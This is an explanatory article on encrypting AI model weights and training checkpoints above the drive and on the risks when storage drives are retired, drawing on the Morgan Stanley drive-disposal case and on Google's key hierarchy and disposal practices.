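# Application-layer encryption of AI model weights and checkpoints at rest

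## What a retired drive can reveal and what encryption above the drive changes

Application-layer encryption protects trained AI models on the drives that store them. The valuable part of a model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The program that writes or stores the weights encrypts them before they reach the drive, so the drive receives only ciphertext, which nobody can read without the key, which is stored elsewhere. Developers can encrypt checkpoints, the saved snapshots from which a training run can resume after a crash, in the same way.

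AI developers and their cloud providers routinely retire, return and resell storage drives, and a drive's contents leave with it. If the application encrypted the model weights and checkpoints before storing them, the owner may be able to release the drive without destroying it. Whether that is safe depends on what else is on the drive and who can get the key.

### Why drives leave, and why operators would rather not shred them

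Most drives leave a site for ordinary reasons. Some fail, and the manufacturer replaces them under warranty, usually on condition that the customer returns the old drive. Others still work but have become too small or too slow, so the operator sells them, moves them to another site or gives them to a recycler. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists sale, donation, transfer and recycling among the ways drives leave. It warns that sensitive data may leave with a drive unless someone sanitizes the drive first, which means making the data on it infeasible to recover.

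Some drives are hard to sanitize without destroying them. Overwriting works on magnetic disks, as Chandramouli and Hibbard note, but not on solid-state drives (SSDs), because flash memory does not overwrite data in place. An SSD writes the new data to fresh cells, and the old data remains for a while in cells that the computer can no longer address. A failed drive that no longer responds to commands is even harder to sanitize because it cannot be told to erase itself. Its platters or flash chips still hold the data, which a recovery laboratory can often read by fitting working electronics.

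Shredding avoids these difficulties, but replacing a shredded drive has become much more expensive. In August 2026 a 30 TB data center SSD cost $22,600, up from $3,460 a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*. A 30 TB hard drive cost $1,216, up from $495. These prices come from VDURA, which sells storage systems that mix the two kinds of drive and so benefits when flash looks expensive. VDURA has also revised one of its own earlier figures sharply upward. There is little doubt that flash prices rose, though, because a separate survey by the market researcher TrendForce put the increase in contract prices at 70–75% in the second quarter of 2026 and another 10–15% in the third. Consumer flash has since become cheaper. Ferreira (2026), in *SSDs, laptops, and phones may get cheaper*, reported a 20% fall in spot prices in November, but attributed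 it partly to the diverging production requirements of consumer and enterprise flash, so data centers can expect little relief.

The difficulty with hard drives is getting them at all. Tom's Hardware reported that Seagate and Western Digital have told investors their data-center drives are sold out through 2027. The trade publication StorageNewsletter reports that manufacturers have already committed a significant part of their 2028 production.

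An operator that shreds a thousand 30 TB SSDs destroys parts that would cost $22.6 million to replace at the August price. Worn drives sell for less than new ones, but the operator could have kept using them elsewhere. A shredded drive normally doesn't qualify for warranty replacement. Some server makers sell contracts that let the customer keep failed drives, but the customer still bears the cost through the contract.

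### How much of a model fits on one drive

A stored model's size is its number of parameters (the individual weights) multiplied by the bytes each one takes. One trillion parameters take 2 TB at 2 bytes each, a common precision for training and running models. Developers often compress a finished model to 4 bits per parameter so that it runs on less hardware, which reduces the same trillion parameters to 0.5 TB, plus a little for the scaling factors that 4-bit formats need.

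A full training checkpoint is much larger, because training needs more than the weights. In a common setup, each parameter takes up 14 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the working copy of the weight, which the processors use in their calculations;
- 4 bytes for a more precise master copy, since many updates are so small that rounding to 2 bytes would wipe them out;
- 8 bytes for the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient (the direction and size of recent corrections) and one of its square, at 4 bytes each.

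That comes to 14 TB for a trillion parameters. Checkpoint sizes vary because some developers store the averages at lower precision or leave out the working copy, which they can recompute from the master copy. A thief with the full checkpoint can continue training the model, but most of the 14 TB is unnecessary for just running it.

Any of these fits on a current drive, such as the 30 TB SSD priced above. Seagate's current generation of hard drives goes up to 44 TB, according to Blocks & Files' *Seagate profits surge as cloud giants snap up HAMR drives* (2025).

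| Contents, for one trillion parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size | Whole copies on a 30 TB SSD | Whole copies on a 44 TB hard drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 60 | 88 |
| Weights at 2 bytes | 2 | 2 TB | 15 | 22 |
| Full training checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB | 2 | 3 |

Large storage systems split big files across many drives, so a retired drive big enough for a whole model may hold only pieces of one, and a piece of a model will not run. But retired drives tend to be moved in batches, and a buyer who takes a pallet from one cluster may get many pieces of the same file. Chandramouli and Hibbard likewise warn that when drives pile up awaiting disposal, material that is harmless on each drive can become sensitive in bulk, and sensitive material can become a high-value target.

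The size of a frontier model does little to protect its weights when someone physically removes the drive, because a full drive is as easy to carry away as an empty one. In its study of how to secure model weights, the research organization RAND (2024) counted size as a help to the defender because terabytes of data are easier to monitor and harder to copy unnoticed. This is a fair point about theft over a network.

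A thief who gets the weights gains a lot compared with what they still have to supply. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. To run the model, the thief also needs computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the architecture (the layout of the model's layers), which they might infer from the structure of the weights. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on the security of AI laboratories, pointed out in a talk that whoever steals the weights can strip out the safety training (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). Retired drives can also come from researchers' own hardware and laptops, where she said weights are sometimes still stored.

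### Three places to encrypt

Chandramouli and Hibbard use the term "point of encryption" for the place on the data's path where it is encrypted on the way to storage and decrypted on the way back. The data is ciphertext between that point and the drive's surface, and plaintext on the other side. Three such points are in common use, and what someone who finds a drive can learn from it differs considerably among them.

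The lowest layer of encryption is inside the drive. A self-encrypting drive generates and stores its own key, and its controller chip encrypts each block of data before writing it to the platters or flash. Unless the owner has set a password, the drive decrypts data for any computer it is connected to, so anyone who plugs it in can read everything. If the owner has set one, a sound drive stores its key only in "wrapped" form, encrypted under another key that the password or some external secret unlocks. Someone who finds the drive then gets only ciphertext, provided the firmware was written properly. In 2018, Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel of Radboud University showed that on several popular SSDs the password had no cryptographic link to the key, so someone with modified firmware could read the data without the password. Self-encryption also allows quick erasure. If the drive still works,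 the owner can have it replace its key, which makes the old contents unreadable within seconds.

One level up, the operating system can encrypt a volume, meaning a formatted section of one drive or several. Linux's LUKS and Microsoft's BitLocker work in this way. While the machine runs, the volume key is in its main memory. A small area on the drive holds a wrapped copy, and what unwraps it may be a passphrase, a key file, a security chip on the motherboard or a server elsewhere on the network. What the finder gets depends on that choice:

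- With a random secret held off the drive, they get ciphertext.
- With a passphrase that a person made up, they can copy the wrapped key and try guesses for as long as they like.
- With a key file on an unencrypted part of the same drive, they get the lot.

Leaving the key file there is tempting because servers have to restart at night with nobody present to type a passphrase. Volume encryption also covers only the volume, so any unencrypted section beside it stays readable.

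Both of these methods protect data only while it is on the storage they encrypt. A program that reads a file from an encrypted volume receives plaintext, and any copy it writes to an unencrypted drive is also plaintext. Chandramouli and Hibbard conclude that storage encryption gives limited protection and should not be the main safeguard for the confidentiality of sensitive data.

Application-layer encryption happens above the operating system, in the program that saves the weights or the service that stores them. That program or service holds the data key in memory while it works. The operating system, the network and the drive handle ciphertext, and copies of the encrypted file stay encrypted wherever they end up. Someone who has only the drive gets ciphertext and some metadata, such as file names, sizes and dates.

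Application-layer encryption has drawbacks. Ciphertext does not compress well and defeats deduplication, the technique of storing identical blocks only once, so the program has to do any compression before it encrypts. Malware scanners cannot inspect the encrypted files, and if the owner loses the key, the weights are lost. Unlike whole-drive encryption, this method protects only the data that the program encrypts. If the same program later decrypts the weights and writes them to a temporary file, that file is plaintext. An operator can use all three methods at once, so that the lower ones encrypt some of what the application misses.

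### Envelope encryption for one file

Encrypting above the drive requires somewhere to keep a key for each of perhaps millions of files. The usual solution is envelope encryption, which encrypts the file with a data encryption key and uses a separate key encryption key only to wrap (encrypt) data encryption keys. A key management service holds the key encryption key and checks who is making a request before wrapping or unwrapping keys for them.

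1. The program generates a random 256-bit number, D. This is the data encryption key.
2. It encrypts the file with D, which gives the ciphertext C = Enc(D, F). A common cipher for the purpose, AES-GCM, also produces a short tag that exposes any later tampering. AES-GCM can take no more than about 64 GiB in one message, so the program cuts a larger file into chunks.
3. It sends D over a protected connection to the key management service. The service encrypts D under the key encryption key K and returns the wrapped key, W = Enc(K, D).
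4. The program writes C and W to the drive, along with a label that identifies K, and clears D from its memory.
5. When a program later needs the file, it reads W from the drive and sends it to the service. The service checks the caller's identity and permissions, recovers D and sends it back. The program decrypts C.

Many services combine the first and third steps in one request, generating D and returning it in both plain and wrapped form. The service often keeps K in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request without releasing them. Stricter schemes release D only to an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading its memory.

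With a second key, the service handles a few dozen bytes per file instead of terabytes, and K never has to leave the service. The owner can also erase data remotely. Once every copy of K is gone, W and every copy of C are useless, including copies on drives that left years ago, as long as nobody kept D.

From the fifth step until the program finishes its work, D is unwrapped in an ordinary server's memory. Operating systems sometimes write the contents of memory to disk when memory runs short or a program crashes, and those contents could include D. This is one reason Chandramouli and Hibbard advise limiting how long any key is in plaintext.

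### What the attacker has, and what has to be true

This section assumes an attacker who obtained a drive after it left the developer's control. They may have bought it at auction, received it at a repair depot or taken it from a recycler's warehouse. They have unlimited time and a decent laboratory, so they can open the case, read the flash chips directly and search areas that the drive hides from an ordinary computer. They cannot log in to the developer's servers, call its key management service or read the memory of a running machine. The section excludes network break-ins and dishonest staff, except where someone who already has the drive gets a key through them.

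Even with unlimited time, an attacker cannot realistically try every key. The NIST draft sets a minimum of 128 bits of security strength for storage. Testing 10^21 keys per second, an attacker would need about 11 billion years to try all 128-bit keys and more than 10^48 years to try all 256-bit keys. Unless someone finds a serious flaw in the cipher, the attacker has to find plaintext or the key.

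That leaves few routes. Either the weights are on the drive in readable form, or the attacker needs a key. The key, or something that will fetch it, is either on the drive or somewhere else. Closing each route gives a condition, and a drive is safe to release only if all three hold:

1. Everything sensitive on the drive was ciphertext from the first write.
2. No usable key or credential is on the drive.
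3. Nobody outside can obtain the key elsewhere, now or later.

Encryption above the drive protects the data on a retired drive only if everything sensitive was encrypted from the first write. If a program saves plaintext weights and encrypts them an hour later, an SSD puts the ciphertext in new cells and may leave the plaintext in the old ones. Hard drives do something similar on a smaller scale. When a drive replaces a faulty sector with a spare, later writes go to the spare and the old sector keeps its data. The requirement also covers temporary files, caches, crash dumps and swap space (the part of a drive that the operating system uses as overflow memory), which the designers of the encryption may not have considered.

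The condition about keys allows wrapped keys, since W is useless without K. It rules out an unwrapped data key that has spilled into swap space, and any credential that the service would accept as proof of identity, such as a password, an access token or a private key. An attacker who finds a working credential in a configuration file can send W to the service, as the training program would, and get D back.

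The last condition is the hardest to check because it depends on what happens away from the drive, after it has left. Chandramouli and Hibbard tell organizations to back up their encryption keys, which helps prevent data loss, but every backup is another place from which a key can leak. The leak can also come years later. Someone who buys a drive in 2026 can keep it and decrypt the data if the key is published by mistake in 2030. If the service wraps its keys with RSA, an older public-key method, a future quantum computer might unwrap them without any leak. Switching to new keys doesn't protect the retired drive, because it still holds the old ciphertext and the old W, and the old K still opens them. The owner can then only destroy the old key, which helps only if nobody has already copied it.

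## Morgan Stanley's retired drives: encryption available but not fully used

The first condition for releasing a drive is that all sensitive data on it was encrypted from the first write. An organization can easily fail this condition if it starts encrypting a storage system already in use. This happened at Morgan Stanley, the US investment bank, in 2018, when it turned on encryption in its branch office servers but older data on them stayed readable. Two years earlier, the bank had also lost control of about a thousand hard drives from its data centers, some of which held unencrypted data. The data was customer records, not model weights, but a drive stores both in the same way, and US regulators documented the case in unusual detail.

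### How the drives came to be sold

The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), which settled charges against Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to the order, in 2016 the firm hired a moving and storage company to clear its two main data centers, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. The movers handled about 4,900 devices. Many held no data, but 53 were disk arrays containing about 1,000 hard drives in total. The movers also took about 8,000 backup tapes.

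The moving company had no experience destroying data. Under the contract, a specialist recycler was to wipe and resell the devices, with 60–70% of the proceeds going to Morgan Stanley. Early in the job, the movers stopped using the recycler and began selling unwiped drives to a second company, which understood that they had already been wiped. That company issued "certificates of indemnification", which recorded only that it had taken over the devices and the risk of loss. The movers forwarded these to Morgan Stanley as certificates of destruction and billed for wiping that nobody had done. Morgan Stanley did not review the certificates, and in May 2017 it lowered its risk rating for the moving company from moderate to low.

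The SEC did not name the companies, but Morgan Stanley did in a court filing reported by the trade publication Resource Recycling (2021). Morgan Stanley said its vendor Triple Crown sold the devices to AnythingIT, which sold them to KruseCom, which destroyed some and sold others online. AnythingIT replied that it had only bought surplus equipment and that nobody had hired it to wipe anything. This fits the SEC's finding that the movers never asked the second company for data destruction.

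Morgan Stanley learned of the problem on October 25, 2017, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed that he had bought hard drives at an online auction and could access the firm's data on them. The firm bought the drives back. In June 2021 it obtained 14 more drives from another buyer, and forensic analysis found at least 140,000 pieces of personal information on 13 of them. The vast majority of the data-center drives were still missing when the SEC issued its order. The only evidence that the 8,000 tapes had been destroyed was an email from the second company, sent about 18 months after the event, saying that they had gone to an incinerator.

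The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined two of the group's banks $60 million. Its *Consent Order* (2020) cited poor oversight of the 2016 project and similar failings in 2019. The SEC imposed a $35 million penalty in September 2022. Six states settled for $6.5 million in November 2023, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Security Lapses Affected Personal Information Belonging to More than 755,000 NJ Residents* (2023). Customers also sued, and Law360's *In re Morgan Stanley Data Security Litigation* (2022) records a judge's final approval of a $60 million settlement. The four sums total $161.5 million, about seven times what a thousand new 30 TB SSDs would have cost in August 2026.

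Morgan Stanley agreed in its settlement with customers to pay for another 12 months of searching for the missing equipment, according to the plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2021). It had notified about 15 million customers, though the states later put the number of people affected at 3.37 million. The firm maintained that it knew of no misuse of the data.

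### Which devices could encrypt, and from when

At least some of the data-center drives held unencrypted personal information. The SEC did not report whether those arrays could have encrypted it, and the OCC did not mention encryption.

Morgan Stanley's branch servers kept fragments of recently opened documents so that staff did not have to fetch them from a data center each time. The servers could encrypt this data, but the SEC found that Morgan Stanley left the feature off until 2018. Even then, because of a flaw in the manufacturer's software, the servers encrypted only newly written data, and older data stayed readable until it was overwritten.

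Morgan Stanley retired about 500 of these servers in 2019. In February 2020 it realized that four were missing, and at about the same time discovered the encryption problem. A wider inventory in 2021 included servers retired before 2019 and showed that another 38 were missing, for a total of 42. S&P Global, citing a Reuters report on court papers, wrote that the firm later recovered the servers that went missing in 2019. The SEC's order mentions no recovery, and the Reuters report may not cover the 38.

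In a letter of July 10, 2020, Morgan Stanley (2020) told customers that a missing server had stored information on "encrypted disks", and that a software flaw could have left small amounts of previously deleted data unencrypted. It did not tell them that the encryption had been off until 2018. The SEC's finding is broader than this account because it covers any older data that had not been overwritten, whether or not it had been deleted. Legal Newsline reported that the firm's 2023 settlement with the states requires it to encrypt all personal information it stores or transmits.

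### Where old plaintext survives

The SEC called the servers' behavior a flaw, but much encryption software works this way by design. It encrypts each block of data as it writes it, so turning it on leaves existing blocks unencrypted. To convert those, the software has to read each one, encrypt it and write it back. Volume encryption often comes with a tool for this, but the tool may let users skip part of the volume. Microsoft's BitLocker, for example, can encrypt only the used space, which is much quicker but leaves the remains of deleted files readable in the free space.

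After application-layer encryption is turned on, the training program usually encrypts only new checkpoints. Old ones stay in plaintext until someone encrypts or deletes them.

Deleting a checkpoint leaves its contents on the drive until new data overwrites them. The file system only removes the file's entry from an index and marks the space as free. Overwriting may happen within hours on a busy, nearly full drive, but it may never happen on a half-empty one. Until then, recovery software can find the data by reading the drive block by block, even though the file no longer appears in any listing.

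Only a small part of a model can survive in the faulty sectors that a hard drive has replaced with spares. A modern sector typically holds 4,096 bytes, so even 10,000 replaced sectors would contain only 41 MB of a 2 TB model. But a 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, so a single replaced sector could preserve a key that the owner thought they had overwritten.

Solid-state drives can hold far more hidden data. An SSD leaves the old version of an overwritten file in place because it writes flash memory in pages of several kilobytes but can erase it only in blocks of hundreds of pages or more. The controller marks the old pages as stale, and later copies any data still in use out of the block before erasing it. To make this work, manufacturers fit more flash than they advertise, typically at least 7% more. On a 30 TB drive that is 2.1 TB, slightly more than a trillion-parameter model needs at 2 bytes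 per parameter.

The spare area is unlikely to hold an intact copy of a model, because SSDs keep erasing stale blocks in the background. They reclaim deleted data so aggressively that sanitization appears to have become easier with flash, according to the article *In Search of Lost Data* (2025). To recover what remains, an attacker would have to read the chips directly, undo the controller's scrambling and error correction, and break any encryption built into the drive. The owner cannot easily check what is left either. Michael Wei and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, who read chips directly, reported in 2011 that none of the usual techniques for overwriting a single file worked on SSDs. Overwriting the whole drive twice was usually enough, but not always.

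### What to do with a store that already holds checkpoints

Suppose a developer saves plaintext checkpoints to a pool of SSDs for a year and then starts encrypting them. Every drive may still contain plaintext. Re-encrypting the old checkpoints doesn't remove the stale pages that hold it. As the pool fills, the drives will erase most of the old data, but nobody can tell from outside when the last of it is gone. Programs may also write new plaintext after the switch, even to drives that had none before.

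Leftover data is less useful for stealing a model than for stealing identities, because a name and a Social Security number fit in a few dozen bytes, while a model needs nearly all of its weights. Splitting files across drives, as Morgan Stanley's arrays did, also offers some protection. The SEC noted that reading the files took a majority of an array's drives in the correct order. For this reason, the firm's policies advised against moving several drives from one array together, unless by secure transport. But the movers carried the shelves with the drives still in place, and the second company sold them that way.

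A thief may not need every drive. Storage systems add redundant data to survive a failed drive, and the same redundancy would fill in for a missing one. A training run also leaves many checkpoints, and consecutive checkpoints late in training may differ little, so a thief might be able to fill gaps in one with pieces of another.

One way to deal with such a drive is to sanitize it before it joins the encrypted pool. The owner moves the data elsewhere and runs the drive's built-in sanitize command, which is meant to reach the spare area and replaced sectors that ordinary overwriting misses. An SSD can usually erase all its blocks within minutes, but a 30 TB hard drive that has to overwrite itself at 250 MB per second needs about 33 hours. Replacing a self-encrypting drive's internal key is quicker still, but it makes all the leftover data unreadable only if the drive has encrypted everything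 since it was new.

A large pool keeps redundant copies, so the operator can work through it a few drives at a time without stopping training. Doing this at the switch makes sense, while the drives still respond to commands. Testing a sample afterwards also makes sense, since Wei and colleagues found that some manufacturers had implemented the erase commands incorrectly.

The alternative is to assume that the drive holds plaintext for as long as it exists. This takes no extra work at first, but the owner must sanitize or destroy the drive when it retires, even if it has stored only ciphertext for the past five years. It also depends on records that last as long as the drive, because an operator that cannot tell which drives were used before encryption was turned on has to treat all of them as plaintext. In early 2017 Morgan Stanley's movers disposed of 61 servers containing 244 hard drives,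 and the serial numbers on the destruction certificate did not match the firm's own list. Each drive had more than one serial number, and the firm and the movers had recorded different ones. By then the drives no longer existed, so the firm had to match the numbers using information from the manufacturers.

### What buyers find on second-hand drives

No study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have measured leftover data on second-hand enterprise drives, the kind that data centers retire. In the closest study, *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence*, Schneider, Fukami and colleagues (2025) examined USB sticks sold as new. They recovered earlier data from 76 of 1,211 cheap sticks (6%) and found no sign of reused chips in 435 expensive ones. Flash chips from scrapped devices can thus carry old data into new products.

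Other studies looked at used consumer drives or at mixed lots, and their rates are much higher:

- In 2003, Garfinkel and Shelat found recoverable data on 49 of 83 second-hand hard drives, as *In Search of Lost Data* recounts.
- In 2019, two companies that sell data erasure and recovery bought 159 used drives on eBay. About four in ten held sensitive information, according to Dark Reading's *Sensitive Data Lingers on Used Storage Drives Sold Online* (2019).
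- Abertay University researchers bought 100 used USB drives and SSDs. TechRadar's *Here's why you should never sell used USB drives or SSDs* reports that 98 looked empty but only 32 had been wiped properly.
- The company Secure Data Recovery recovered data from 35 of 100 used hard drives, according to TechRadar's *Millions of deleted files recovered in hard drives purchased online*. Only one drive was encrypted.

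Some of these companies sell products or services that address the problem, and cheap drives from online auctions may not be representative of those from data centers with formal disposal procedures. However, Secure Data Recovery did not try to repair the 30 damaged drives in its sample, so a better-funded laboratory might have recovered more. Retired server drives do reach the public. More than 250 readers told the German publisher heise that hard drives they had bought as new were used, mostly from a Seagate server range. Seagate traced most of them to equipment makers or a cloud provider, according to heise's *Hard disk fraud*.

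Most buyers of used storage devices don't examine them closely. In a Swiss survey, *Security and Privacy with Second-Hand Storage Devices*, many buyers formatted the device straight away and none used forensic tools. An intelligence service would look more closely. China's Ministry of State Security warned in a notice about retired industrial equipment (中国科技网, *废旧设备数据残留莫轻视 可能导致敏感信息外泄*, 2026) that foreign agencies may buy used devices and storage media to recover the data, but it gave no example.

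There appears to be no public case of model weights leaking through a discarded drive. The outsiders who reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 did so by guessing where it was located (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened. Morgan Stanley found out about its drives because a buyer chose to tell it, and a buyer who recognized valuable weights might well keep quiet.

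## Google's storage system: keys kept away from the drives

Morgan Stanley turned on encryption in servers that already held readable data. Google avoids that problem because its storage systems encrypt customers' files before writing them to a drive, as Google Cloud explains in its documentation on default encryption (last updated in May 2024). These files can include the checkpoints of any AI developer that rents storage from Google.

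### From a file to encrypted chunks

When a customer uploads a checkpoint, the storage system applies envelope encryption to many small pieces of it:

1. It splits the file into chunks of up to several gigabytes.
2. It generates a new data encryption key for each chunk. Two chunks never share a key, even if they belong to the same customer or are on the same machine.
3. It encrypts each chunk with AES-256, preferably in the GCM mode.
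4. It sends the data key to Keystore, Google's central key service. Keystore wraps the data key under a key encryption key and returns it.
5. It stores the encrypted chunk together with its wrapped key, and copies the chunk to other places, still encrypted, in case a drive fails.

When a program asks for a chunk of the file, the storage system first checks that the program is allowed to read it. The storage system then sends the wrapped data key to Keystore, which checks that the storage system is allowed to use the key encryption key, unwraps the data key and sends it back. The storage system usually decrypts the chunk itself and passes the plaintext to the program.

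Using a separate key for each chunk limits the damage if a key leaks. At 1 GB per chunk, a 14 TB checkpoint has 14,000 data keys, and a thief with one of them can read only 1 GB. When a customer changes a chunk, the system encrypts the new version with a new key.

Google also encrypts inside the drives, using AES-256 and a separate key for the device. This second layer covers everything a machine writes, including data that bypasses the storage system, such as a crash dump containing an unwrapped data key.

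There are some exceptions. A few services may encrypt several customers' data with the same data key, and a small number of old disks use AES-128. Google also protects metadata, such as a file's size and upload time, less strictly than the contents.

### The keys above the data keys

Google also wraps Keystore's own keys with other keys, which it stores in smaller, more closely guarded systems.

| Key | What it encrypts | Where Google keeps it |
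|---|---|---|
| Data encryption key | One chunk | Beside the chunk, in wrapped form |
| Key encryption key | The data keys of one storage service | Keystore, on ordinary production machines |
| Keystore master key | The keys in Keystore | Root Keystore, on dedicated machines in each data center |
| Root keystore master key | The keys in Root Keystore | The memory of those dedicated machines, with backups in safes |

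No other key wraps the top key, so in normal operation Google holds it only in the memory of a limited number of machines. A machine that starts up gets the key from one that is already running, and the machines regularly compare their copies. A region would lose the key if all its machines restarted at once, so Google also keeps copies on secure hardware devices in safes at several locations. Only a few employees have access to them.

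Keystore handles far more requests. Google runs thousands of copies of it around the world so that storage systems can get keys quickly. Most storage systems also store their own intermediate keys, so they do not have to request a key from Keystore for every chunk.

All the keys in this hierarchy are symmetric, meaning the same key encrypts and decrypts. A future quantum computer that could unwrap RSA-protected keys would therefore not help someone who has one of Google's old drives.

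A drive from this system does well on the first two conditions for release, because its contents were ciphertext from the first write and the data keys stored with them are wrapped. The third condition, that nobody outside can ever obtain the key elsewhere, is harder to meet. Google regularly replaces its key encryption keys, but it keeps the old ones to read old data and backs them up so that they are "indefinitely recoverable". If an old key encryption key leaked years from now, it could expose data on a drive sold today. Each key encryption key covers a large part of a storage service, so one leak could expose chunks on many drives.

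### What a hardware security module adds

Keystore is software running on ordinary servers. Google designed it so that nobody can export the storage systems' key encryption keys, but that protection depends on the software and the servers. A hardware security module (HSM) does the same job in a tamper-resistant device. Google's customers can keep the key encryption keys for their own data in HSMs through its Cloud HSM service.

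According to Google Cloud's *Cloud HSM architecture*, the HSM creates the key and wraps it under another key that only HSMs in the same location hold. Google can store the wrapped key in an ordinary database because only an HSM can unwrap it. Someone who copied the database, or bought a drive that once held it, could not use the keys. The HSM also signs a statement, which the customer can verify, that the key cannot be extracted.

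Callers can reach the HSM only through Google's key management service, which checks their identity and permissions and passes on only authorized requests. The HSM does the calculation and returns the result.

Google also limits what any one employee can do. Several members of the Cloud HSM team must approve each change to an HSM's configuration, and data center technicians have no access to its settings or storage. Customers who pay for a dedicated section of an HSM can likewise require at least two of their own administrators to approve every change.

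An HSM would be poorly suited to encrypting the checkpoint itself. Google's key management service accepts at most 64 KiB per request, according to Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*. At that limit, encrypting 14 TB would take about 214 million requests, and all the data would have to travel to the service and back. With envelope encryption, the HSM wraps only the 32-byte data keys, which total less than half a megabyte for 14,000 chunks.

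In this arrangement, an HSM keeps the key encryption key from being copied, but it has to give the data key to any authorized caller. In a client-side encryption service described by Google Cloud, for example, the service verifies the user's identity, the HSM decrypts the data key, and the service sends that key to the user's software. An intruder who takes over an authorized program can request one data key after another in the same way, without seeing the key encryption key in the HSM.

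When a Google storage service uses a customer's HSM key, the key management service checks that the storage service may use the key, but does not check the person who asked for the file. A researcher with access to a folder of checkpoints can therefore read them without any permission on the key, and so can someone who has stolen the researcher's password.

The time an unwrapped data key then stays in a server's memory varies. When customers supply their own keys, the storage devices hold the unwrapped chunk keys in memory until the read or write is complete, according to Google Cloud's *Customer-supplied encryption keys*. For a virtual machine's disk, Google Cloud keeps the unwrapped key in the memory of the software that runs the machine until the customer stops or deletes the machine, which could be months later if it is used for training.

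### How much spreading a file over many drives helps

If a storage system spreads an unencrypted 14 TB checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model evenly over 10,000 drives, each drive receives about 1.4 GB, or 4.2 GB if the system stores three copies. At 14 bytes per parameter, 1.4 GB holds 100 million parameters, or 0.01% of the model, which is far too little to run it. Someone who found a drive would also have to work out where its data belongs in the checkpoint, which the storage system usually records on other machines.

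The protection weakens as checkpoints accumulate. Suppose the system keeps 100 checkpoints, and a buyer gets 500 of the 10,000 drives. Those drives hold only 5% of any one checkpoint. But if the system chose drives at random for each save, the probability that none of the 100 saved versions of a particular part is on the buyer's drives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The buyer therefore has some version of about 99.4% of the model.

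A model assembled from those parts might work badly unless all 100 checkpoints came from late in the run. If the system always put the same part of the model on the same drives, the buyer would still have only 5%.

Spreading data across drives does not protect small secrets such as keys, and it applies only to the shared storage system. Servers that train or run a model often keep a copy on a local drive for fast loading, and a thief who gets that drive may have all the weights. Encryption protects a complete copy as well as it protects a fragment, so spreading the data adds a useful obstacle but cannot replace encryption.

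### What Google and Microsoft do with retired drives

Google sanitizes its retired drives even though their contents are encrypted. Google Cloud's May 2024 documentation on data deletion describes its earlier practice. Google tracked each drive by barcode from arrival to destruction. When it retired a drive, authorized staff overwrote the drive with zeros and then checked in several steps that no data remained. If they could not erase it, they stored it securely until they could crush or shred it.

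In *The future of media sanitization at Google*, Pescitelli (2025), who directs data center information security at Google, announced that the company would start replacing overwriting with cryptographic erasure in November 2025. Under the new method, Google deletes the keys that encrypt the data, and a separate mechanism verifies that they are gone. Pescitelli wrote that modern drives had become too large and complex for overwriting. Google had also been destroying a significant number of drives each year because they failed verification after erasure, and it now expects to reuse more of them.

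Pescitelli wrote of deleting "media encryption keys", which probably means the keys for the encryption inside each drive. Deleting a key encryption key from Keystore would be impractical because other drives still in service depend on it. The encryption inside a drive uses a key that belongs to that drive alone, so it is useful when the drive leaves service, even if it may look redundant before then. Once Google has deleted that key, a leak from Keystore should not expose the drive's contents.

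This depends on the drive's own encryption working properly, which it did not on several of the SSDs that Meijer and van Gastel tested. Even if the drive's encryption failed, an attacker would still need keys from Google to decrypt the chunks underneath.

Microsoft's Azure cloud also encrypts stored data by default, but the company still sanitizes and shreds the data-carrying parts of drives it retires, according to its *Sustainable by design*. In a recycling pilot announced in April 2025, Microsoft and its partners processed about 50,000 pounds of shredded drives and other materials, according to Western Digital's *At-Scale, Hard Disk Drive Rare Earth Material Capture Program Successfully Launched* (2025). A data center hard drive weighs roughly 1.5 pounds, so this was at most about 33,000 drives.

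Microsoft's data center rules also require two members of the operations team to supervise any storage media leaving the secure area, and authorized staff to stay with the media until it is destroyed. Some equipment must be destroyed on site.

Microsoft reports that it reused or recycled 90.9% of its servers and components in 2024. Because recycling can include shredding, the figure does not show how many drives remained intact.

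### Why they sanitize encrypted drives

The reason is probably not distrust of the encryption itself. Google overwrote drives for nearly two decades, and when that became too difficult, it chose to rely more on encryption. Neither company has suggested that someone who finds a drive could break AES.

A better explanation is that shredding protects against mistakes. An operator with very many drives cannot be certain that every program on every machine encrypted everything it should have. Suppose that one drive in 10,000 holds readable data because of a software fault or a wrong setting. An operator that retires 500,000 drives a year would then release 50 such drives without knowing which ones. Shredding every retired drive prevents this whatever the cause, while cryptographic erasure prevents it only if the drive's own encryption covered the data that the other layer missed.

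Some customers also demand more than key destruction. The UK's Ministry of Justice asks its cloud providers to destroy the encryption keys or erase the drive with software, and then to demagnetize the drive, physically destroy it or both. It can also require them to hand over drives so it can destroy them itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sanitizes its drives before they leave its control, and outside auditors may test how it disposes of them, according to its *Data Center Controls*. Physical destruction suits auditors because they can watch it happen, whereas it is much harder to show that no copies of a key remain.

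In *Magnetic media destruction question*, a discussion on a cryptography mailing list, a former employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory recalled a similar demand from 2001, when he or she tested a Google search appliance there. The appliance had copied sensitive material from the laboratory's network, and the laboratory would not return the drive until it could verify that the data was gone. The former employee thought this might have led to a rule that drives could leave the data center only as destroyed material, but this is one person's recollection.

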